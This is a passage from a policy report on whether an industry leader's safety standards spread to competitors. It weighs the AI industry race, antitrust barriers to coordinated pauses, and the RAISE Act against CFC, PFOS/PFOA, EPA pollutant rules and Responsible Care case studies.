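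The same data are somewhat encouraging for careful leaders, because players were more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. They did so even though, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) notes of the same game, Unsafe pays more in every round whatever the opponent does. However, the players were not running companies and had no business assets at stake.

### Rivals who would welcome a pause

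Karnofsky thinks neither game describes the AI industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that some companies he does not name, not far behind the leaders, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone would fit the prisoner's dilemma, where a company also benefits from its rival's caution. But in the dilemma both companies would rather be careful together than cut corners together, so they have something to negotiate over. Karnofsky says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem at all. He probably means that some companies would refuse a joint pause even if they could trust everyone to keep it.

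In the first table, B would then get perhaps 1 instead of 4 when both companies are careful. B cuts corners whatever A does, and it would rather both companies cut corners (2) than both be careful (1). More trust wouldn't change that. B would be careful only if the rewards or penalties changed, or if it saw the danger differently. This is a stronger reason for pessimism than the dilemma itself, but it rests on Karnofsky's judgement of companies he doesn't name, and he allows that the situation could change.

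When a leader refuses work on safety grounds, a rival can take it, as happened with the Pentagon. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said it would supply its models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's worries, though critics think the deal leaves the military a lot of freedom. The refusal lost Anthropic business and did not keep AI off those networks. But Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so consumer demand may have made up for some of the lost business.

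### Investors and suppliers

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that investors and computing suppliers, who make billion-dollar training runs possible, will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out wanting to be safe must act like any other profit-seeker to keep its funding. Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and thinks events at Anthropic support their argument.

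Her evidence is Karnofsky's account of working under the scaling policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different conclusion would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, competition can weaken a standard before anyone rewrites it, by making people reluctant to find that it applies. But he attributes the pressure to the damage a lone pause would do to the company, and does not mention demands from investors.

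Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public is more relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Commitments that large give it a strong reason to keep selling new models, whatever its shareholders think about safety. He also finds that Anthropic plays down in the filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company may expect investors to dislike such sacrifices. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission.

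Yet investors had given Anthropic $141 billion by then, when its reputation for caution was well known. Its founders also keep most of the control, which should protect them from impatient shareholders. Investors have their own reasons to worry about safety, too. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that failures could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. Investors may still underrate precautions, because they see a delayed model's effect on the next quarter's sales but don't see the accidents that were prevented. Gallagher gives no example of a company that lost funding or chips because of a safeguard, which is the evidence the argument most needs.

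### Whether the companies made the race themselves

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned against leaving AI unregulated, rejects competition as an excuse for AI companies. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He says the companies spent years stalling broad regulation, and he thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He finds Anthropic the most striking case because it talked the most about safety.

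Tegmark thinks the companies could have stopped competition from wearing standards down and chose not to. On his account, a firm cannot easily claim to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma if it lobbied against the penalty that would have ended the dilemma for everyone. Public records could largely settle whether companies lobbied this way, but it is much harder to check what binding rules would have achieved. The charge also fits some companies better than others at different times. Gallagher notes that Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, though she also thinks the company then responded to the law with a deliberately thin document.

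### What would count against this view

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader will drop precautions as its rivals catch up. If a leader kept a precaution that held it back substantially, such as a long delay before release, while its lead shrank, that would be evidence against the model. Precautions that barely hold a company back are a poor test, since it can keep them however close the race is.

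The view would also look weaker if firms often benefited from waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can push firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait for a rival's experiments to reveal the dangers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to competing businesses and finds that profit can lead both the supplier and its customers to invest in safety, but that a legal minimum would make them invest more.

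According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. They gave up nothing by agreeing, though their response would be odd if they saw a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that even Anthropic will not slow down alone. It would mean much more than these statements of support if one of the companies delayed a finished model and the others did not hurry to take its customers.

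## The case that a leader's standard spreads only when law follows

Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. In his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) takes this gap as a sign that any race to the top is slow. He accepts that competition can make products safer. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its maker hurries to fix it, and a rival whose model has the same fault has to do the same. But this pressure does not ensure that no company acts unsafely, and Adler thinks that requires a legal minimum. On this view, the law would require every company to take precautions that a leader has shown to be feasible.

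Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.6 percent. If four of them copy a precaution that cuts their own risk to 0.5 percent, that chance falls to 3.9 percent. If the fifth copies it too, it falls to 2.5 percent. Voluntary copying by four companies therefore achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement, which would be a success for most products. But the fifth company now accounts for about half of the remaining risk, and the other four can't bring the overall chance below 2 percent whatever they do. Adler's argument therefore matters most where even a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year is too high.

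### How the cleanest plants set the minimum

The US Clean Air Act has applied this view to hazardous air pollutants since 1990. Before then, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over these pollutants and issued standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than 100 pollutants and told the agency to base its limits on what the better plants in each industry already achieved.

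The EPA sorts plants into categories, collects emissions figures through questionnaires and other sources, and ranks the plants (EPA, 2015). Under the U.S. Code, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 percent achieve. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The agency may set stricter limits after considering costs, but these minimums apply regardless of cost, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001).

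Take an invented category of 50 plants. Twelve percent of 50 is six, and the six cleanest plants release 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 pounds of a pollutant for every ton they produce. The minimum standard for existing plants is

(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) / 6 = 4 pounds per ton

The other 44 plants have to cut their releases to 4, and so do the two plants in the top six that release 5 and 7. A new plant has to match the best plant, which releases 2.

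In a category with fewer than 30 plants, the agency averages the best five. In larger categories, it leaves out any plant that only recently reached the strictest emission rate the law recognises for its industry, generally within 18 months before the agency proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues it. If the 2-pound plant had reached that rate last year and the seventh-cleanest plant released 8 pounds, the average would rise from 4 to 5. The exclusion presumably exists to keep one early adopter's new equipment from immediately becoming a requirement for every other plant.

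The leaders don't have to persuade anyone. A clean plant's figures count the same whether its owner is conscientious or just happened to buy better equipment. In the inequality from the start of this report, a rival now weighs the cost of the precaution against a large legal penalty and some chance that inspectors will catch it, rather than against customers' goodwill. Plants can choose their own methods as long as they meet the limit.

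The rule could discourage leadership, though, because an owner with several plants in one category may hesitate to make one of them exceptionally clean if its results could tighten the limit for the rest. The method also needs a common measure for ranking performance. Factories can be compared in pounds per ton, but there is no agreed measure of how well an AI company protects its models from theft or misuse.

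### Which volunteers keep their promises

Regulators also run voluntary programmes, many of which require very little of their members. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) gives the example of WasteWise, an EPA programme that a company could join by filling in a short online form, with no obligation to spend anything more. Another programme gave its members marketing support whatever results they achieved. Companies in these programmes could therefore get the reward for a precaution without having to take it.

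Toffel and Short studied whether regulators can learn anything useful from a company's more demanding promise. EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor their own compliance systematically and report the violations they find. Self-reporting is a burden, and it should be a heavier one for a firm with a lot to hide. The researchers examined whether industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that committed to police themselves afterward had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and whether inspectors scrutinized them less.

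Both fell on average, but the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities with clean compliance records. There was no evidence of either effect among facilities with a history of problems. Regulators seem to have distinguished between the two groups, since they did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the poor performers.

This is a better result than most voluntary programmes achieve. A review that Toffel and Short cite found that participants in such programmes improved their environmental performance no more than non-participants did. Still, self-policing helped most at the plants that least needed it. It may free inspectors to spend more time on the bad plants, but those plants still need inspecting. The study also concerns promises made to a regulator that could already fine the firm, so it is poor evidence of how well a promise would work without a law behind it.

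### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and puff up foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the company's shift from early resistance to eventual support for a ban.

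The first precaution against CFCs spread ahead of the law. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large consumer brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and a dozen states considered bills, but Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the market moved faster than the politicians. This counts against the claim that a standard spreads *only* when law follows. But customer pressure did not carry the standard to Europe, where governments rejected the American approach and producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

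DuPont had pledged in the 1970s to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but when EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, it helped organise a trade association to oppose them. Its scientists had already identified several replacement chemicals, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research as political pressure faded in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

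In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. That September DuPont publicly supported an international agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions, but maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. In the same statement it said that neither the market nor regulators had provided the incentives needed to commercialise CFC substitutes. It thought that with those incentives, substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years.

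This is about the best evidence for the legal view. No change in the chemistry was needed, and the industry's leader believed it could make the safer product, but it would not do so while customers could still buy the cheaper one.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported it, partly because the alternative was faster regulation at home, but opposed an immediate reduction. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, and its chairman refused in March. That month a scientific group called the Ozone Trends Panel reported that 1.7 to 3 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already been lost. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop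 making CFCs as substitutes became available.

DuPont at first gave no timetable for phasing out CFCs. But in April, fifteen companies that used CFCs to make foam food containers agreed to switch to safer substitutes by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC division, later committed the company to a full phase-out by the turn of the century. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas still presented the Protocol as the best way to control global emissions.

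In June 1990, a little over two years after DuPont's pledge, governments meeting in London agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. That January, DuPont had told Congress that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", in a statement preserved by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Less than two years later, after new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, the company moved its own deadline up to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). A firm's estimate of how disruptive a precaution would be can fall quickly once the firm expects to have to take it.

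The science explains the timing of the 1988 pledge well. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and he and Steed recommended cutting production as soon as the report came out. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. They may not have needed to, because Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already settled its commercial direction in 1986. The science explains that earlier decision less well, since DuPont said then that resolving the key uncertainties could take decades.

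DuPont's commercial motive is easier to see in 1986. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too much capacity, and the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the coolant was a small part of their costs. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year and described DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes. DuPont could also win credit by moving first, and a vice-president urged his colleagues to announce the phase-out before a rival did.

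But the profit depended on a ban. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had left them undeveloped. By 1986 the ozone hole had made regulation likely again. That threat moved DuPont, which then helped bring about a wider law. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy, so without it the law may well have come later or been weaker.

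Limits in the law also restricted how far the standard spread. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners, notes that the company's full-page advertisement in 1992 promised to stop selling CFCs only in the United States and other developed countries. The Protocol allowed developing countries to keep using CFCs until 2010. Falkner (2005) regards the 1987 agreement as a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that became effective only through later revisions.

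### 3M leaves, and DuPont carries on

The second phase-out began on 16 May 2000, when 3M (2000) announced that it would stop making a family of chemicals used in its Scotchgard fabric protectors, in grease-resistant food packaging and in firefighting foam. No regulator could easily have forced it to stop. The products brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales. The best known of the chemicals is PFOS, which repels both oil and water and does not break down in the environment. 3M was also giving up a related chemical, PFOA. The trade article *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons* (edie) put the cost to the company at $200 million. 3M's shares rose by nearly 5 percent on the day of the announcement.

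Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, thinks 3M withdrew the chemical mainly because it was committed to responsible environmental management. The company had found traces of PFOS in the blood of the general population and told EPA. Further studies found it in fish, birds and sea mammals around the world. EPA could have restricted PFOS fairly easily if it had been a new chemical. But it was already on the market when the law on toxic substances passed in 1976, so EPA would have had to prove an unreasonable risk and consider the available replacements. EPA had tried this with asbestos, banning it in 1989 after almost ten years of work and a 45,000-page record, but a court threw the ban out. Higgins concludes that a ban on PFOS was too unlikely to have driven 3M's decision.

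That seems too generous to 3M. On the day of the announcement, EPA (2000) said that the phase-out followed its negotiations with the company. Even without the power to ban a chemical, EPA could tell the public that the chemical was building up in their blood. Higgins thinks that a public fight over chemicals found in carpets and popcorn bags could have been disastrous for 3M's image. He also allows that fear of future lawsuits may have played a small part. He drew partly on conversations with a 3M representative, who told him that the company was not really concerned about liability, but a company in that position would be expected to say so whether or not it was true.

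For PFOS, the law then kept other companies from filling the gap 3M had left. In March and December 2002, EPA issued two rules limiting new uses of the chemicals. American companies last reported making PFOS to the agency in 2002, and neither of the next two data collections it describes, in 2006 and 2012, found any manufacture or import above the reporting threshold. PFOS was probably easier to restrict because its main American maker had already abandoned it.

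The outcome was different for PFOA, which DuPont had bought from 3M to make Teflon. When 3M stopped making it, DuPont began making its own. The leader's withdrawal removed a supplier but not the demand, as the pessimists of the previous section would expect. In the terms of the inequality, 3M's example did not lower the cost of leaving for DuPont, whose business depended on the chemical much more than 3M's did.

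The wider phase-out started almost six years after 3M's announcement. In January 2006 EPA asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M's subsidiary Dyneon, to cut PFOA in their emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010 and to work towards eliminating it by 2015. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Calls for End to Releases of Chemical in Teflon Process* (2006) described the step as rare for the federal government. All eight had signed up by 1 March, according to EPA's *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program*. Each reported its progress every year, usually against its 2000 figures. Interim results in Thomasnet's *Voluntary effort makes progress in reducing LCPFCs* listed DuPont among four companies that had met the 2010 target. By 2016 all eight said they had met the final goals. Most had switched to other chemicals, while some had left the industry, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*.

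This programme fits the legal view only loosely. The government named the companies, set the dates and collected the reports, but participation was voluntary. DuPont may have agreed in 2006 to give up what it had kept in 2000 partly because EPA had asked its competitors to do the same at the same time. As in the assurance game, each firm needed to believe that its rivals would act too, and a public request to all eight was probably more convincing than 3M's departure had been. Companies may also have feared regulation if they refused.

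A voluntary programme has limits that a law might not. The eight participating companies reported their own success, and some used more than one baseline year. Other companies had promised nothing, and EPA warns that they may still produce, import and use PFOA. American regulators also have no authority over a factory abroad that sells to customers abroad, so the eight could meet every target while production grew elsewhere.

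### Rules that suit the leader

If a leader profits from a rule, people have good reason to ask whom the rule is meant to benefit. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and new equipment over more sales than a small rival can, so it may support an expensive rule precisely because the rival will struggle to comply.

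The CFC case supports this suspicion. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners from the international rules and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. The substitutes were hard to make, and each large company planned to specialise in certain ones, which would limit competition further. Developing countries complained in London that richer countries had caused most of the problem. They got a fund to help them pay for the change, but governments rejected a requirement that companies license their technology.

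However, a leader that invites regulation cannot be sure how far it will go, and DuPont did not get the rules it wanted. Congress imposed a windfall tax in 1990 that took some of the profit producers would have made from the shortage of CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, less harmful relatives of CFCs that DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40 percent of future demand. Meanwhile, electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or not to clean them, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

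Maxwell and Briscoe think regulators should look for alliances like the one between environmentalists and DuPont, which they call "the green and the greedy." I think they're partly right, but it depends on what the rule does. A CFC limit that helps DuPont also protects the ozone layer, while a licensing rule that mostly creates paperwork might help the leader just as much and protect nobody. I would also want to see whether the leader still supports the rule after legislators add a tax, a stricter deadline or free access to its technology.

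Legislators can also exempt small firms. According to Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York's RAISE Act applies to companies that spend more than $100 million training the most capable AI models. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it and disclose critical safety incidents, and they must not release a model that their own tests find unreasonably dangerous. Start-ups far below the threshold are exempt, which answers the complaint about small rivals, but a developer that could build something dangerous for less would be exempt too.

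### Why companies cannot simply agree

Companies could agree on a precaution among themselves without a new law, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts treat the clearest violations, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

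CFCs show why agreements among competitors to limit output are legally suspect. If the largest producers had privately agreed to hold output at its 1986 level, they would have propped up the price of a barely profitable product. Maxwell and Briscoe remark that outsiders might have seen DuPont's proposed limits as an attempt to do this anyway. Governments could impose the same freeze by treaty and then tax the profits.

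An agreement among AI companies to pause could face the same problem. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) imagines several companies agreeing to tell one another when a model fails a safety test and to stop developing similar models until they have fixed the problem. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. Antitrust law leaves a company free to pause alone, because there is no offence without an agreement, but the company would lose more that way than if its rivals paused too.

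OpenAI's charter comes close to the line between a decision made alone and an agreement with a rival. The company promises that if a careful rival is near to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead suggests that a promise merely to stop competing could count as a decision made alone. Assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which might create an agreement. The promise is vague enough that it may never be tested.

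Many kinds of cooperation are legally much safer than a pause. Companies can share techniques, report accidents to one another and test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but used only models already on the market. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks this may reflect fear of regulators. Felstead also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share some safety information. But uncertainty about the law can stop even lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what companies could do together. That December the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm.

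In March 2026 Felstead proposed several ways to fix this. Congress could amend a law that already protects joint research. The law requires courts to weigh a qualifying project's benefits and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. His amendment would allow restrictions linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a process that is open, temporary and subject to review. Congress could also create an antitrust exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Without Congress, the agencies could write new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research, or the Justice Department could give an advance opinion on a particular plan.

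The open process and the time limit matter because companies that may lawfully stop work together would be tempted to call an ordinary slowdown a safety measure. Somebody independent would have to confirm that the danger was real and that the pause ended when it had passed. An exemption would also permit cooperation but not require it. It could help companies that each want to pause if the others do, but a company that sees its rivals' pause as a chance to catch up could decline to join, and the others could not lawfully act together against it. Adler's legal minimum would still be needed for that company.

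## Chemicals: whether firms that sign a safety code behave differently

In October 1989, the American chemical industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, required every member to adopt a code called Responsible Care. More than a thousand chemical companies did not belong, so researchers can compare plants whose owners signed the code with plants whose owners did not. Such a comparison is rarely possible in other concentrated industries because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, almost every firm adopts a code at about the same time. Since 1987, chemical plants that handle more than a certain amount of toxic material have also had to report their releases to the EPA, whether or not their owners signed the code.

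### A code written after Bhopal

In polls that King and Lenox cite, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. The Bhopal accident caused much of this decline. Barnett and King quote an insurance broker who said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything associated with chemicals. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, said that however well Dow performed, an accident at another company would hurt everyone.

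This is why the largest chemical companies, such as Dow and DuPont, had the most to gain from a code. General Electric also made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to protect. King and Lenox tested this reasoning against the 1990 membership list. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Firms were more likely to be members if they were bigger, were better known, concentrated on chemicals, or polluted more than others of their size and type.

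However, 89 percent of the participating plants in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data belonged to firms that had been in the association before the code took effect. Those firms had to sign the code to keep their membership, and with it the association's lobbying and public relations, so signing was weak evidence that a company wanted to be more careful.

### What members promised

The code consisted of ten general principles and six sets of management practices, with more than 100 practices in total. The practices covered pollution, workers' health, fire and leak prevention, transport, customers' handling of products, and communication with people who lived near a plant. They specified which procedures to run and which specialists to employ, but each company set its own targets for results.

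Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association told companies that they could "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they reported continued progress. It relied on embarrassment among chief executives to get members to comply, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." In principle the association could expel a persistent offender, but King and Lenox found that it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

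The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To check whether they did, an advocacy organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 facilities in 1992 and asked each of them nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

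The nuclear industry's code was more strongly enforced. Its safety institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), assesses members' plants. Twice it gave its assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. In the inequality from the start of this report, *F* is the penalty for a firm caught without a precaution. It was close to zero for a chemical company that ignored its code, but for a nuclear operator it could be the loss of a plant's income.

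Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But he noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them, which would make cooperation easier even without the commission. His conclusion rests on a detailed history of one industry and lacks the comparison between members and outsiders that the chemical industry allows.

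### Members against non-members

King and Lenox made the first large comparison of this kind. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, because the reported chemicals ranged from food colouring to phosgene, a chemical weapon, and a simple total in pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the quantity at which an accidental spill requires emergency action. This is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

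Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members did. The difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' year-to-year changes. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes all lasting differences between firms, which relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust the production figures behind the estimates of plant size. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80 instead. Read cautiously, King and Lenox's results show no sign of a benefit and only weak signs of harm.

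The industry as a whole did much better than this suggests. Its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction. Progress also sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among firms that had not signed. Their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the leaders' code raised their rivals' standards more than their own. But Congress also tightened the law on hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so the timing alone doesn't show that the code caused the faster improvement.

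### How self-selection misleads

Some figures seem to support the code. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at plants owned by firms that signed it and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. Over ten years, those rates amount to a cut of 71 percent at members' plants and 23 percent at the others.

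But the two groups were very different. Members' plants averaged 264 employees, while the others averaged 102. Members' plants also released about three times as much toxic air pollution per employee and tended to be in more polluting branches of the industry. Because members had more pollution to cut, they might have cut more even without a code.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. An industry has 100 dirty plants that each release 10 tons of a pollutant a year and 100 clean plants that each release 2 tons. A new law makes the dirty plants cut their releases by 40 percent and the clean ones by 10 percent. The industry also has a voluntary code, which changes nothing. The owners of 80 dirty plants sign it for the good publicity, but the owners of only 20 clean plants sign.

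| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (80 dirty plants, 20 clean) | 840 tons | 516 tons | −39% |
| Non-members (20 dirty plants, 80 clean) | 360 tons | 264 tons | −27% |

The members' lead of 12 percentage points comes entirely from which plants joined.

Self-selection can also make a code look worse than it is, for example if firms join because they are struggling to reduce their pollution and want help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found signs of this. When they controlled for plants' size, industry and past pollution but not for the decision to join, membership was associated with roughly a fifth more pollution per employee. Simple comparisons of the same plants could therefore make the code look successful or unsuccessful, depending on which comparison was used.

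To separate the code's effect from the decision to join, the researchers needed an instrument, meaning something that made a plant more likely to be in the programme but did not otherwise affect its pollution. A firm signs for all its plants at once, so they used the circumstances of its *other* plants. For example, if local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has to make some of the cuts the code calls for anyway, so joining requires less extra work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, even though that plant faces no new local pressure. If plants in that position then pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the code is probably the reason.

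This works only if cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it easier to clean up in Louisiana. For example, an engineer who took a new technique from one plant to the other would spoil the comparison. The researchers found no sign of this problem in their statistical tests, though such tests cannot prove that an instrument is sound.

The working paper covers 2,735 plants, and its corrected estimate of the effect of membership was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a 2 percent reduction in pollution per employee to a 12 percent increase. The published version of 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, joining would have cancelled about four years of progress. The estimate changed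 considerably between the two versions, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but neither version supports the claim that signing the code reduced pollution.

The working paper also estimates what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined it. It finds, with 90 percent confidence, that 377 of them would have polluted more per employee and 17 would have polluted less. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better in the programme than clean ones, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Toffel and Short found the reverse for self-policing, which helped mainly at plants with clean records.

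A code might make pollution worse because inspectors relax when a company joins, or because managers treat membership as a substitute for spending money on the plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention both possibilities but did not design their study to distinguish between them.

### Accidents may be different

The same two researchers got a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three. After correcting for self-selection, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

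Before that correction, members had a higher accident rate than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The favourable result therefore depends on the model's estimate of the rate members would have had without the code. That estimate is 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate for non-members.

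That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with another of the model's estimates. For a narrower group of accidents, those that involved process safety or broke rules related to the code, the model estimates that members would have had 6.70 per 100 plants without the code. The total includes these accidents, so it cannot be only 4.31. The reductions in total accidents and in the narrower group were statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

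The researchers also tried matching, which compares each member's plant with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so the estimate implies that the code prevented a little under 30 percent of the accidents members would otherwise have had. This estimate is more believable, although matching cannot account for unrecorded differences. The reduction would still be worthwhile, and the researchers value it at $180 million a year.

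A code could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. A company that has an accident faces claims and higher insurance premiums, whereas it could release several of the reported pollutants without breaking any rule. Safety also improves when senior managers focus on it, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. Reducing pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant or adding equipment to treat the waste. In the inequality, preventing accidents had a low *C* and a high *L*, while cutting pollution had a high *C* and a low *L*. The code may have reminded managers to take precautions that were already in their companies' financial interest. They may also have put accidents first because the code was a response to Bhopal.

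The benefit, if it was real, may not have lasted. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They suggest that the code helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a system modelled on Responsible Care. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had shown at the time that such a programme prevented accidents.

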